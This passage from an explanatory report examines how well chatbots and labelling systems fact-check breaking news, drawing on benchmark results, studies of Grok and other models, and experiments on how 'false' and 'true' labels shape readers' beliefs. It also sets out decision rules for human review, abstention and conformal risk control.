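| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 68% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 81% | 76% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 83% | 71% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 78% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 24% | 67% | 69% |
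| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 34% | 84% | 36% | 34% |

At the first cut-off, none of the 22 models was as accurate in inference mode as the program that always answers "ambiguous". Macro F1 gives a fairer comparison because it weights the three answers equally. The program would score 30 percent on it, against 64 percent for GPT-5.2, which found some of the claims that early evidence could settle. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly gave firm verdicts on most claims that nobody could yet check.

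The overall ranking partly rewards guessing. A model that always gave the answer the evidence supported would score 49 percent in classification mode at the first cut-off, so the six models that scored higher must have guessed some answers correctly. Xu and colleagues warn that high scores at this cut-off often reflect guessing, but they still include them in the average. Without the two classification scores from that cut-off, Qwen3-235B no longer leads GPT-5.2, and both average 76.8 percent.

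They also treat a large gap between the two modes at the first cut-off as a sign that a model recognises missing evidence. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, at 38 points. But the program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of 51 points, so a wide gap may only show that a model gives that answer often.

GPT-5.2 rarely endorsed a falsehood once there was evidence against it. On the headline day, it correctly rejected 1,157 of the 1,390 fake claims and called only three real. It called 147 ambiguous and returned nothing for 83, which Xu and colleagues attribute to safety filters. A platform that labels only posts judged "fake" would have left the other 233 unmarked. These counts cover only fake claims, so they don't measure how often GPT-5.2 raised false flags.

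Some of that caution may have been sensible, because the evidence was only page titles, source names and dates. One fake claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous", which counted as an error. Xu and colleagues say the evidence contradicted the claim, but it is hard to see how headlines could rule out a private demand. They had told o4-mini to write fake claims with fabricated details and ambiguous claims with details that are hard to confirm. Either instruction can produce a claim that no headline supports or contradicts, so the answer scored as correct may sometimes depend on which instruction o4-mini was following.

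The cut-offs also don't test the first hours after an event, when people most want an answer. The second set of evidence includes everything published on the headline day, and most of the claims had an answer by the end of that day. A user who asks about an explosion ten minutes afterwards has far less to go on. A rerun on 4,222 claims from December 2025 gave similar results for eight of the models, but companies have since released much stronger ones. LiveFact also leaves out pictures and video, although they caused many of the mistakes that journalists and fact-checkers have documented.

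### Fake pictures of real events

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views on X. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined Grok's 312 replies to users who asked about the video. Grok sometimes both confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Before a community note appeared on the post, 31 percent of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance and did so 67 times, but still sometimes called the video real.

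The 31 percent figure comes from one video and is not an error rate for the whole conflict, since DFRLab collected about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the war but did not grade them all. The dividing line is also approximate, because X doesn't record when a note first appears and the researchers had to rely on the earliest screenshot that showed it.

A second AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it authentic in several replies, relying on accurate coverage from outlets such as CNN and CBS News. The coverage was evidence that Iran had attacked Israel, but not that the video was real footage of an attack.

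Grok made much the same mistake fifteen months later. When Donald Trump hosted a state dinner for Xi Jinping on September 24, 2026, an altered photo circulated in which Elon Musk seemed to be balancing cutlery on a finger. In *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) describes asking Grok more than once whether the photo was real. Grok kept answering that it was, citing the people, clothing and room, which all matched the event because someone had altered a genuine Getty Images photograph. ChatGPT and Gemini called the picture fake, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was too little evidence to tell. The photo had no community note when Novak published the next day.

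One picture isn't enough to show which chatbot is best. But Grok's verdict was wrong when it was given, and a lack of evidence doesn't excuse it, because the original photo was widely available online. Comparing the fake with the original would have revealed the change, while more news about the dinner would only have made the fake look more plausible.

Grok can hold back a verdict. DFRLab also looked at more than 170 of Grok's replies about a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim.

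### Real material called fake, and what corrections change

Since February 2026, Full Fact has asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months, but it doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Most of the errors were missed falsehoods, in which a chatbot accepted a fake picture or a wrong caption.

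Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. People were sharing the footage with a false caption, so a "misleading" label on such a post would have been correct, but not for the reason Gemini gave. Grok's error was a clearer false flag. The Metropolitan Police shared a video of the crowd at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London, and Grok claimed that it showed an anti-lockdown protest from 2020, according to Full Fact.

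People make false flags of this kind too, and a chatbot can help correct them. After a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, several posts claimed that images from the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. The Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh traced key footage to the school. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh's findings and, by April 8, had mentioned it 560 times in replies about the war. ASL19, which publishes Factnameh's work, looked only at these mentions, so it would have missed any replies in which Grok dismissed real footage without citing Factnameh.

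Publishing a correction often, but not always, improves chatbots' answers. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window changed its answer after Full Fact published its check. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the footage of the market fire AI-generated, and Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York. Chatbots may also be unable to read some corrections. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and another 22.6 percent didn't know whether they did.

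OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google retested the same claims on the Gemini website and reported that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. This is some evidence that the consumer product does better, but little evidence of how Gemini would have answered in the first hours, because Google ran the retest only after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were presumably online.

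### Old rules and new elections

Voting rules are a good test of whether chatbots use current pages, because dates and deadlines change while old pages stay online. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports on a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the US midterm elections. Researchers asked seven AI products common questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

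In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. On the same questions, 32 percent of responses in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 percent in English.

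Gardner doesn't separate answers that were once right from those that never were. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) does, using a September test covering ten states. The full dataset had 2,400 responses, 400 from each model. Of the answers to general questions in English, 6 percent were outdated, another 6 percent were inaccurate, and a further 16 percent were incomplete or unclear.

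In two responses, the model Muse Spark gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, which is a day late. Election Day was November 4 in 2025, so the model may have combined the old date with the new year. If so, an outdated fact led to a date that was never right, which makes it hard to sort errors into "outdated" and "inaccurate".

Both studies tested answers to questions rather than verdicts on claims, so they don't measure false flags or missed falsehoods. But a chatbot that relies on last year's deadline would presumably reject a true post that gives this year's deadline and confirm a false post that gives last year's. The wrong answers in both studies were already wrong when given, even where the source page had once been right.

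### What a verdict on live news needs

A verdict on live news should show when the model gave it and how recent its evidence was, because a reply posted today may rest on a page from last year. Grok's replies on X show the time of posting, but readers can't tell from this how old the evidence is. When DFRLab studied Community Notes, there was no public record of when a note first appeared.

The system also needs a way to answer "unverified so far", separate from "false" and "impossible to verify", because only "unverified so far" implies that a better answer may be coming. Copilot's reply about the dinner photo and Grok's replies about Qaani come close, but they didn't indicate when to ask again.

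The third requirement is a date for rechecking. How soon that should be depends on how many people are seeing the label and how quickly the facts may change. Suppose a label gets v views an hour, the facts have a small chance λ of changing in any hour, and the operator considers one check as costly as misleading c readers. Checking every T hours costs c/T an hour. When the facts change, the label stays wrong for T/2 hours on average, so it misleads about λ × v × T/2 readers an hour. The total cost is lowest when:

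T = √(2c / (λv))

If a check is just worth the effort when it keeps 10 readers from being misled, the facts change about once in 200 hours, and the label gets 1,000 views an hour, the operator should check every two hours. Once views fall to 10 an hour, every 20 hours is enough. With a single schedule for all labels, the operator would therefore check popular posts too rarely or little-viewed ones too often. New evidence, such as an official statement or a community note, should also trigger an immediate check.

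Some AI companies avoid stale answers by relying on outside sources for facts that change. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Anthropic announced a trial in early 2024 in which election questions to Claude would bring up a link to a voting-information site, because the company did not train the model often enough to provide real-time information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a plan to show live vote counts from the Associated Press in the United States and Brazil, and US voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. This approach probably works better than rechecking stored answers, but it requires a partner that keeps the facts current, and no such partner exists for most rumours.

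None of the chatbots or note systems in these cases gives a date for rechecking its verdicts, and none combines all three features. A chatbot may answer correctly the next time someone asks, but its earlier reply can stay in the thread unchanged.

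## What labels do to belief and trust

A wrong label misleads people only if they believe it. Readers who ignore labels or reject verdicts they dislike avoid some of a checker's mistakes, but they also lose the benefit of its correct verdicts. Readers may also draw conclusions from a missing label, so a checker can change what they believe about posts it never examined.

### ChatGPT's verdicts on forty headlines

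In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied how 2,159 Americans responded to fact-checks of 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true. The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, whether each headline was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

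In March 2023 the researchers randomly assigned participants to see no fact-checks, to see ChatGPT's answer under every headline, or to choose each time whether to see it. Some participants rated whether each headline was accurate, and others whether they would share it. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among participants who saw every answer and 0.3 points lower among those who could choose, but neither difference was statistically significant. ChatGPT caught 90 percent of the false headlines, but its answers did not measurably help people tell true headlines from false ones.

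Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Averaged over all the headlines, these changes account for roughly 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which discernment fell. ChatGPT's 18 correct flags did little to offset this because they produced no significant drop in belief.

The rise after an "unsure" verdict suggests that abstaining may not be harmless. ChatGPT often began its unsure answers by saying that the claim was possible, and some readers may have taken that as mild support. DeVerna and colleagues point out that in earlier research, by contrast, people took uncertain fact-checks as a sign that a claim was false. The wording may therefore matter a good deal. The comparison between people who saw these answers and people who saw none was randomised, but the researchers had not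 planned to break the results down by verdict. There were also only four headlines in one group and two in the other, so the results may reflect something peculiar to those stories.

Fact-checks written by a person raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines. This comparison is less reliable than a randomized one, because the researchers added the group between March and June 2024, after reviewers asked for it, and did not randomly assign people between it and the group that saw no checks. The human checks also opened with a clear and correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT hedged on most true headlines. A model that answered as clearly and correctly might have done just as well. The more recent survey experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand supports this possibility, since its participants' beliefs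 became more accurate after they read a model's fact-check.

When participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, those who looked were 29 points more likely than those who didn't to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. This doesn't show that the answers increased belief, because participants may have looked mainly when they already believed the headline, hoping for confirmation, and then disregarded the answer. People who question a chatbot also choose what to ask about, so they may respond differently from people who see a label they never requested.

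### What readers infer from a missing label

If a platform marks false posts and the post about Tannery Bridge carries no mark, a reader may conclude that someone checked it and found nothing wrong. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) gave that name to the rise in belief in unlabelled items when other items carry warnings. They also showed that even a careful reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, will make the same inference.

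Suppose a reader thinks a post is equally likely to be true or false. The reader also believes that the system flags 90 percent of the false posts it checks and 5 percent of the true ones. If the reader thinks it checks 40 percent of all posts, then a false post has a 36 percent chance of a flag (0.4 × 0.9) and a true post a 2 percent chance (0.4 × 0.05). A false post will therefore go unlabelled 64 percent of the time, and a true one 98 percent. After seeing no label, the reader should believe the post with probability:

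0.98 / (0.98 + 0.64) = 0.60

Suppose a reader gives a post a 0.50 chance of being true, and the system flags 5% of the true posts and 90% of the false posts it checks. If the post has no flag, a reader who thinks the system checks every post should raise that chance to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 0.90. A reader who thinks it checks a tenth of posts should raise it only to 0.52. If the post is flagged, the chance drops to 0.05 for both readers, because the flag shows that the system checked it.

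This suggests that wider coverage makes each remaining miss more credible, at least if readers notice that coverage has grown. That is an inference from the model, as Pennycook and colleagues did not vary coverage within an experiment. Wider coverage also leaves fewer misses, so this isn't a reason to check fewer posts. In this example, average belief in false posts would be 0.41 if the system checked 40 percent of posts and 0.14 if it checked them all, provided readers knew what share it checked.

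Labels can do harm when readers overestimate the share of posts the system checks. If readers think it checks 40 percent of posts but it checks fewer than about 21 percent, the labels raise average belief in false posts above its starting level of 0.5. A platform could easily cause this by advertising its fact-checking without saying what share of posts it covers.

Pennycook and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For half of the participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187 and raised that of the other false headlines to 0.229. Both effects were small, perhaps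 because many people overlooked the warning.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw the headlines unmarked. Another saw a hard-to-miss red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of 16 true ones. The table gives the share of headlines that people would consider sharing.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
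|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE" ones, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. About 38 percent of that group thought the unstamped headlines had been checked and found true. They had some reason to think so, because they had read in the instructions that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines, which would include about 12 of the 20 unstamped ones. But four of those 20 were false, and they benefited from the inference along with the true ones.

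Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings will increase the average credibility and spread of false headlines if fewer than a third of those headlines get one. The break-even point is 32 percent based on sharing in the second experiment and about 21 percent based on accuracy ratings in the first. The effect may also be weaker, as the model predicts, on a platform where people assume that most posts are unchecked.

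In both experiments, the warnings worked better on false headlines that suited a participant's politics than on those that didn't. This counts against the worry that unwelcome corrections make people believe falsehoods more strongly.

### Accurate news under a wrong warning

When ChatGPT called true headlines false, people believed them less. This is an example of the tainted truth effect, in which a true item loses credibility after someone wrongly labels it false. The idea comes from research on eyewitness memory, where warning people about misleading information can lead them to discard accurate details too.

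One experiment on political news in 2017 had 434 Americans watch a video of three short speeches in Congress and then read an article about them. Some participants then saw a warning that part of the article was inaccurate. When the article was entirely correct, people who saw no warning later recognised about 75 percent of the facts from the speeches, compared with about 69 percent for those who saw it and 59 percent for people who had read only a vague summary. The false warning therefore removed some, but not all, of the benefit of reading accurate news, though its effect was statistically significant in only one of three comparisons.

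The warning was a general one about an article, and the researchers tested what people remembered from the video, so the result may not apply to a "false" label on one claim. But the warning also made the article seem less credible, whether or not it contained errors. If labels on posts do the same, a false flag could make readers trust a reliable local newspaper's other stories somewhat less, and a count of wrongly flagged posts would not include that loss of trust.

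Correct labels can do similar harm. According to a summary in *Fact-check?*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found in survey experiments that fact-checks, media-literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible. People may conclude from repeated corrections that the news is generally unreliable, which would add to the doubt about true news that Pfänder and Altay found.

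Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found that labels on pictures had both kinds of side effect. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts, each with a picture and a claim. Half of the claims were true and half of the pictures were AI-generated, in every combination. One group saw no labels, a second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-generated picture, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

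The label described only how someone had made the picture, but participants treated it as a clue to whether the claim was true. They correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures slightly more often when the picture carried a label (84.9 percent of the time) than when it did not (82.1 percent). But participants who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than participants who saw no labels.

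The first of these side effects resembles the tainted truth effect and the second the implied truth effect, although the labels did not call anything false. Labels reading "false" might have stronger effects, because they address the claim directly. The experiment provides less evidence about real photographs wrongly labelled as AI. Participants in the group with wrong labels did not judge claims with real photographs significantly differently, but each saw only four such mistakes.

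### How far readers trust an automated verdict

Most participants in that experiment expected users to lose trust in a labelling system if they noticed mistakes. But the participants themselves were poor at noticing mistakes, so a platform can't count on readers to discover its errors. In the group where every label was correct, 67 percent thought they had seen AI pictures without a label, compared with 72 percent in the group that had seen them. For real photographs wrongly labelled as AI, the figures were 49 and 53 percent. The group that saw labelling errors also went on using the labels to judge claims.

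People also have little idea how accurate an automated checker is. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) asked 302 Americans to estimate the accuracy of a checker they were about to see. The average guess was 70 percent, but guesses ranged from 0 to 100. In a second study, 1,072 people read a false claim that falling gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. The researchers then told them that a checker was either 67 or 97 percent accurate and showed them its correct answer, that gun ownership had not changed.

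People who thought the checker was 97 percent accurate believed the false claim less afterwards, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In both groups, supporters of gun control were more likely than opponents to keep believing the claim, but the gap was about a third smaller when the checker's stated accuracy was high. Supporters also rated the checker as less reliable than opponents did, although it had given everyone the same correct answer. People showed similar partisan reactions when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok.

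Amaddio and colleagues had no group that read the claim without a correction, so their study can't show how much either checker reduced belief. They also tested only a correct verdict. A high accuracy figure presumably makes a wrong verdict more persuasive too, and the study can't show whether the benefit of more persuasive correct verdicts would outweigh the harm from more persuasive wrong ones.

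A true accuracy figure can also mislead. The invented checker in the second section judges 95 percent of posts in a general feed correctly, but only 27 percent of its flags there are correct. A reader who knows the first figure and sees a "false" label will naturally conclude that the post is almost certainly false, when it is more likely to be true. A "false" label should instead be published with the checker's precision on posts of that kind.

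Research on whether people trust a machine more or less than a person is mixed. Amaddio and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which US adults rated labels from algorithms as less effective than labels from professional fact-checkers. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, examined what such preferences depend on. They gave 291 US adults a human or AI checker that relied on evidence, tell-tale features of fake news, or a method it did not explain.

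Participants' trust depended on how strongly the interface made them think that algorithms are more objective and precise than people, or that algorithms lack human judgement. Participants understood the checker's approach better when it relied on evidence, but they also thought more about its lack of human judgement. Chatbots that search the web and cite pages also rely on evidence, and showing it may help readers follow a verdict while reminding them that a machine weighed the evidence.

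### The true posts that people doubt

The experiments so far mostly concern "false" labels, but much of what people ask about may be true. For *Fact-check?*, published in October 2026, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 queries in which X users asked Grok whether a post was true. The queries were a 10 percent random sample of those from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample and judged 51.4 percent of them true.

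That percentage reflects Grok's verdicts and may differ from the share of posts that were true. As a partial check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge 600 sampled queries. On the claims it could resolve, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. If Perplexity's answers were correct, 50.2 percent of the posts would be true, which is close to Grok's figure because the disagreements in each direction largely cancel out. The two models could still share mistakes. The percentage also leaves out 22 percent of the posts Grok answered about, because it gave a mixed answer or declined to judge them.

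Community Notes contributors can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, and others can rate them, but X's published code allows only notes that call a post misleading to appear in public. Contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the questioned posts. Raters marked these notes helpful in 61 percent of ratings, compared with 50 percent for critical notes. X stopped giving confirming notes a status in March 2022 because raters often thought the post didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them without displaying them, and its documentation describes a plan to change this. Under the present rule, an AI note writer gains nothing by confirming a true post, which may be why every AI note in the R Street Institute's count called a post misleading.

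Professional fact-checkers rarely publish "true" verdicts. In a dataset covering 39 organisations, only 8 percent of verdicts were "true", and the share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers and rated 74 percent of claims "true". So the shortage probably depends more on how organisations choose claims than on how they judge them.

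Few of the questioned posts carried a visible correction. X displayed a note on 7.0 percent of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6 percent of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts were right, about one in five of these notes appeared on a true post. Of the notes on posts that Grok judged true, 37 percent addressed matters such as missing context or outdated details without disputing the main claim, so they were not false flags in the ordinary sense.

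Coverage of 7 percent is well below the 21 to 32 percent at which warnings in the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues had no net effect on average belief in falsehoods. If the effects were the same size on X, the notes would make the average doubted falsehood slightly more credible. The effects are probably smaller on X, because users see few notes and may realise that most posts go unchecked. And someone who has just asked Grok about a post has clearly not taken the missing note as proof that it is true.

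### Whether "true" labels would help

Adding a "true" label would let readers infer that a post without a label is unchecked. In the model above, if every checked post gets one label or the other, a missing label carries no information and belief stays at 0.5. Consistent with this, adding "TRUE" stamps in the stamp experiment cut the share of people who thought unstamped headlines were verified from 38 to 16 percent, and willingness to share unstamped falsehoods fell from 36.2 to 26.9 percent.

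However, the stamps had effects beyond those the model predicted. People who saw them were less willing to share unstamped headlines, even true ones. They were willing to share 35.2 percent of unstamped true headlines, while people who saw no stamps were willing to share 40.9 percent of true headlines. Across stamped and unstamped headlines together, adding "TRUE" stamps reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 4 percentage points and of true ones by about 1. That is a good trade-off, but it depended on three-quarters of the true headlines having stamps. If the effects stayed the same size at lower coverage, people would distrust more true headlines, and below about 53 percent coverage they would share fewer true headlines than if the platform used no stamps. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because people who know that most posts are unchecked have little reason to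 distrust one without a stamp.

Confirming true news also has a direct benefit. Most of the benefit of the human fact-checks in the headline study came from confirming true headlines, and people became 11 points more willing to share the three headlines that ChatGPT correctly called true. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis found that people doubted true news more in studies that showed headlines with pictures than in those that used text alone. Social media posts usually have pictures, so true posts may need confirmation more than the average result suggests.

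A false post would do more harm with a "true" label than with no label. If the system checks 40 percent of 1,000 posts, half of them false, and makes errors at the rates given above, it catches 180 of the 200 false posts it checks and misses 20. If it labels only the posts it judges false, a reader who knows these rates gives each of the 20 missed posts a 0.60 probability of being true. If it also labels posts "true", the 20 missed posts get that label, and the reader's belief in them rises to 0.90. But belief in the 300 false posts that the system never checked falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Average belief falls from 0.41 to 0.36 for false posts and rises from 0.59 to 0.64 for true ones.

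Readers would thus be better informed on average, but 20 falsehoods would be labelled "true". Whether the labels are worth using depends on what those 20 are. A wrong "true" label on a harmless rumour about Tannery Bridge would matter little, but one on false advice about a medicine could do enough harm to outweigh all the gains. Neither DeVerna and colleagues nor Pennycook and colleagues measured how people respond to a wrong "true" label, because none of their false headlines carried one. In the model, readers adjust their beliefs by the right amount, but people who trust a checker too much would believe the 20 posts even more firmly.

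How often a "true" label is wrong depends on the share of checked posts that are false. In a general feed where 2 percent of posts are false, only about 2 in every 1,000 of the same checker's "true" labels would be wrong, but readers would learn nothing new from most of them. Among posts that people doubt, where about half may be false, nearly 1 in 10 "true" labels would be wrong. Labelling those posts "true" does more good than harm only if the harm from a wrong label is less than about 9.5 times the benefit of a right one. For health claims and voting instructions, the ratio could easily be higher, so an operator would need stronger evidence before confirming them.

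A correct "true" label can also mislead. Readers may take it to cover everything in a post, including a photograph from another year or an insinuation that nobody checked. A note that confirms one stated fact, such as "Tannery Bridge closed on Monday, according to the roads department", avoids much of this.

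## When the model should abstain or pass a claim to a person

When a model's verdict on a post is doubtful, a platform can pay a person to check the claim or let the model answer "unsure", instead of flagging the post or leaving it alone. Both options have drawbacks, so they are worth using only where the model is likely to be wrong. They help only if the model's confidence shows which verdicts are doubtful, and human review also helps only if the person catches the model's mistakes.

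### Adding a person to the decision rule

Let R be the cost of a human review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. As before, leaving a post alone has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Review is the cheapest of the three when R is below both, which means that p lies between two limits:

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

If we assign a loss of 4 to a false flag, 1 to a missed falsehood and 0.5 to a review, a person should review posts with a probability of falsehood between 0.5 and 0.875. The post about Tannery Bridge, at 0.7, should therefore go to a person. Leaving it alone would give an average loss of 0.7 and flagging it 1.2, compared with 0.5 for a review. The table shows how the range changes with the assigned losses.

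| | False flag (F) | Missed falsehood (M) | Review (R) | A person checks when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.875 |
| Cheaper review | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.94 |
| Dearer review | 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.825 |
| More dangerous if missed | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.875 |
| Both errors ten times as bad | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.99 |

As the cost of review rises, the band narrows from both sides. It disappears when a review costs 0.8, and the platform returns to a single threshold, which is also 0.8. In the last row, both errors are ten times as bad. This wouldn't change the two-way rule, which depends only on the ratio of F to M. But review now costs much less relative to an error, so a person should see nearly every post that isn't almost certainly true or false.

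R includes reviewers' wages and the harm a false post does by spreading while it waits for review. If more posts fall in the band than reviewers can handle, the platform should use a higher value for R until the band holds only as many as they can review. This leaves them with the posts where a review helps most.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong 10 percent of the time, the band in the first row narrows to 0.69 to 0.84, and reviewing the bridge post saves almost nothing. If they are wrong more than about 19 percent of the time, no post is worth reviewing at that price.

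A chatbot with no reviewer can use the same rule to decide when to answer "unsure", with R as the harm from leaving the user without a verdict. R is above zero, partly because some readers may take "unsure" as mild support for the claim.

### Whether abstentions fall on the errors

Selective prediction means letting a model answer only when it is confident enough. Suppose a model judges 100 claims and gets 10 wrong, and the operator withholds the 20 verdicts with the lowest confidence. If those 20 include 8 of the errors, the error rate on the remaining 80 falls to 2.5 percent. If the model's confidence is unrelated to whether its verdicts are correct, the 20 will include about 2 errors and the rate will stay near 10 percent.

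Repeating this at every cut-off gives a curve of the error rate against coverage, the share of claims answered. If the confidence scores are informative, the curve starts near zero and climbs to the model's overall error rate at 100 percent coverage, whereas useless scores give a roughly flat curve. The operator can then choose a point with an error rate and coverage it can accept.

Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checking system that could abstain on 57 true and 38 false claims about subjects such as history, medicine and mathematics. The system gave GPT-5.4 web search, two scholarly search tools and the ability to run code. After up to eight rounds of gathering evidence, the model had to label each claim "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". It labeled six claims "uncertain" and got 97.8 percent of the other 89 right.

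The same model with ordinary web search, however, answered all 95 claims and got 97.9 percent right. Each version made two errors, so the selective system gave up six answers without reducing the number of errors. The search version must have judged at least four of those six claims correctly. Yang points out that five of the six abstentions rested on web pages, news or forums, which the system ranks as weaker evidence than academic papers or official documents, but most of the other claims rested on such sources too. With so few errors to prevent, this set of claims was probably too easy to show whether abstaining helps.

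A better test finds out what the model would have answered if it hadn't abstained. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *I-CALM* with factual questions about little-known subjects. They let each model answer or abstain, then made it give its best guess whenever it had abstained. When they simply told GPT-5 mini to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88 percent of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53 percent of those that would have been right.

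Zong and colleagues then told the model it would score 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. They also asked for a confidence rating and added some principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini withheld 64 percent of the wrong answers and only 19 percent of the right ones. Under those scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70 percent. But the model was right on just 64.5 percent of the questions it answered, so it must have answered many on which it should have abstained. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, did slightly better. An operator may therefore do as well by setting a confidence cut-off as by explaining the stakes to the model.

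### What conformal risk control guarantees

An operator may want a firmer guarantee, such as that no more than 5 percent of its published verdicts will be wrong. Conformal risk control is a family of methods for choosing a confidence cut-off that meets such a target. The operator runs the model on claims whose truth it already knows and measures the error rate above each possible cut-off. It adds a margin for chance error in the sample, then lowers the cut-off as far as it can while the error rate plus the margin stays within the target.

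Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple version of the margin for n answered claims:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the promise fails. If δ is 10 percent and the model answered 1,000 known claims, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a 5 percent target requires an observed error rate of 1.1 percent or less. With 300 claims the margin is 7.1 points, so even a perfect score would not be enough to certify the 5 percent target. Kotte also tests tighter formulas that can certify a target with less data.

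The method works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but it doesn't make the model itself more accurate. If a model is wrong on 20 percent of claims and the target error rate is 5 percent, it must abstain on at least 15.8 percent of claims, even if it abstains only on those it would have gotten wrong. The general minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the error rate without abstention and α is the target. The model must abstain more often if its confidence is a less reliable guide to which answers are wrong.

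The guarantee also covers only the average over all answered claims. A model could meet a 5 percent error target overall while getting a quarter of its verdicts on vaccines wrong. An operator worried about false flags would need to set a separate target for the share of flags that are wrong. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the label in the known set. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes the same point about models that write database queries, whose reported risk depends on the reference labels. Fact-checkers often disagree on contested claims, so a 5 percent guarantee there would mostly limit how often the model disagrees with whoever supplied the labels.

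Changing news causes a more basic problem because it can break the guarantee's assumption that the known and new claims are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and dealt them into two piles. An operator might choose its cut-off using last month's claims, most of which reporters had already covered, then apply it to this morning's claim about Tannery Bridge, which may have a single source. The share of false claims can also jump when a rumour spreads, and people who post falsehoods can change their methods once they learn what the system catches.

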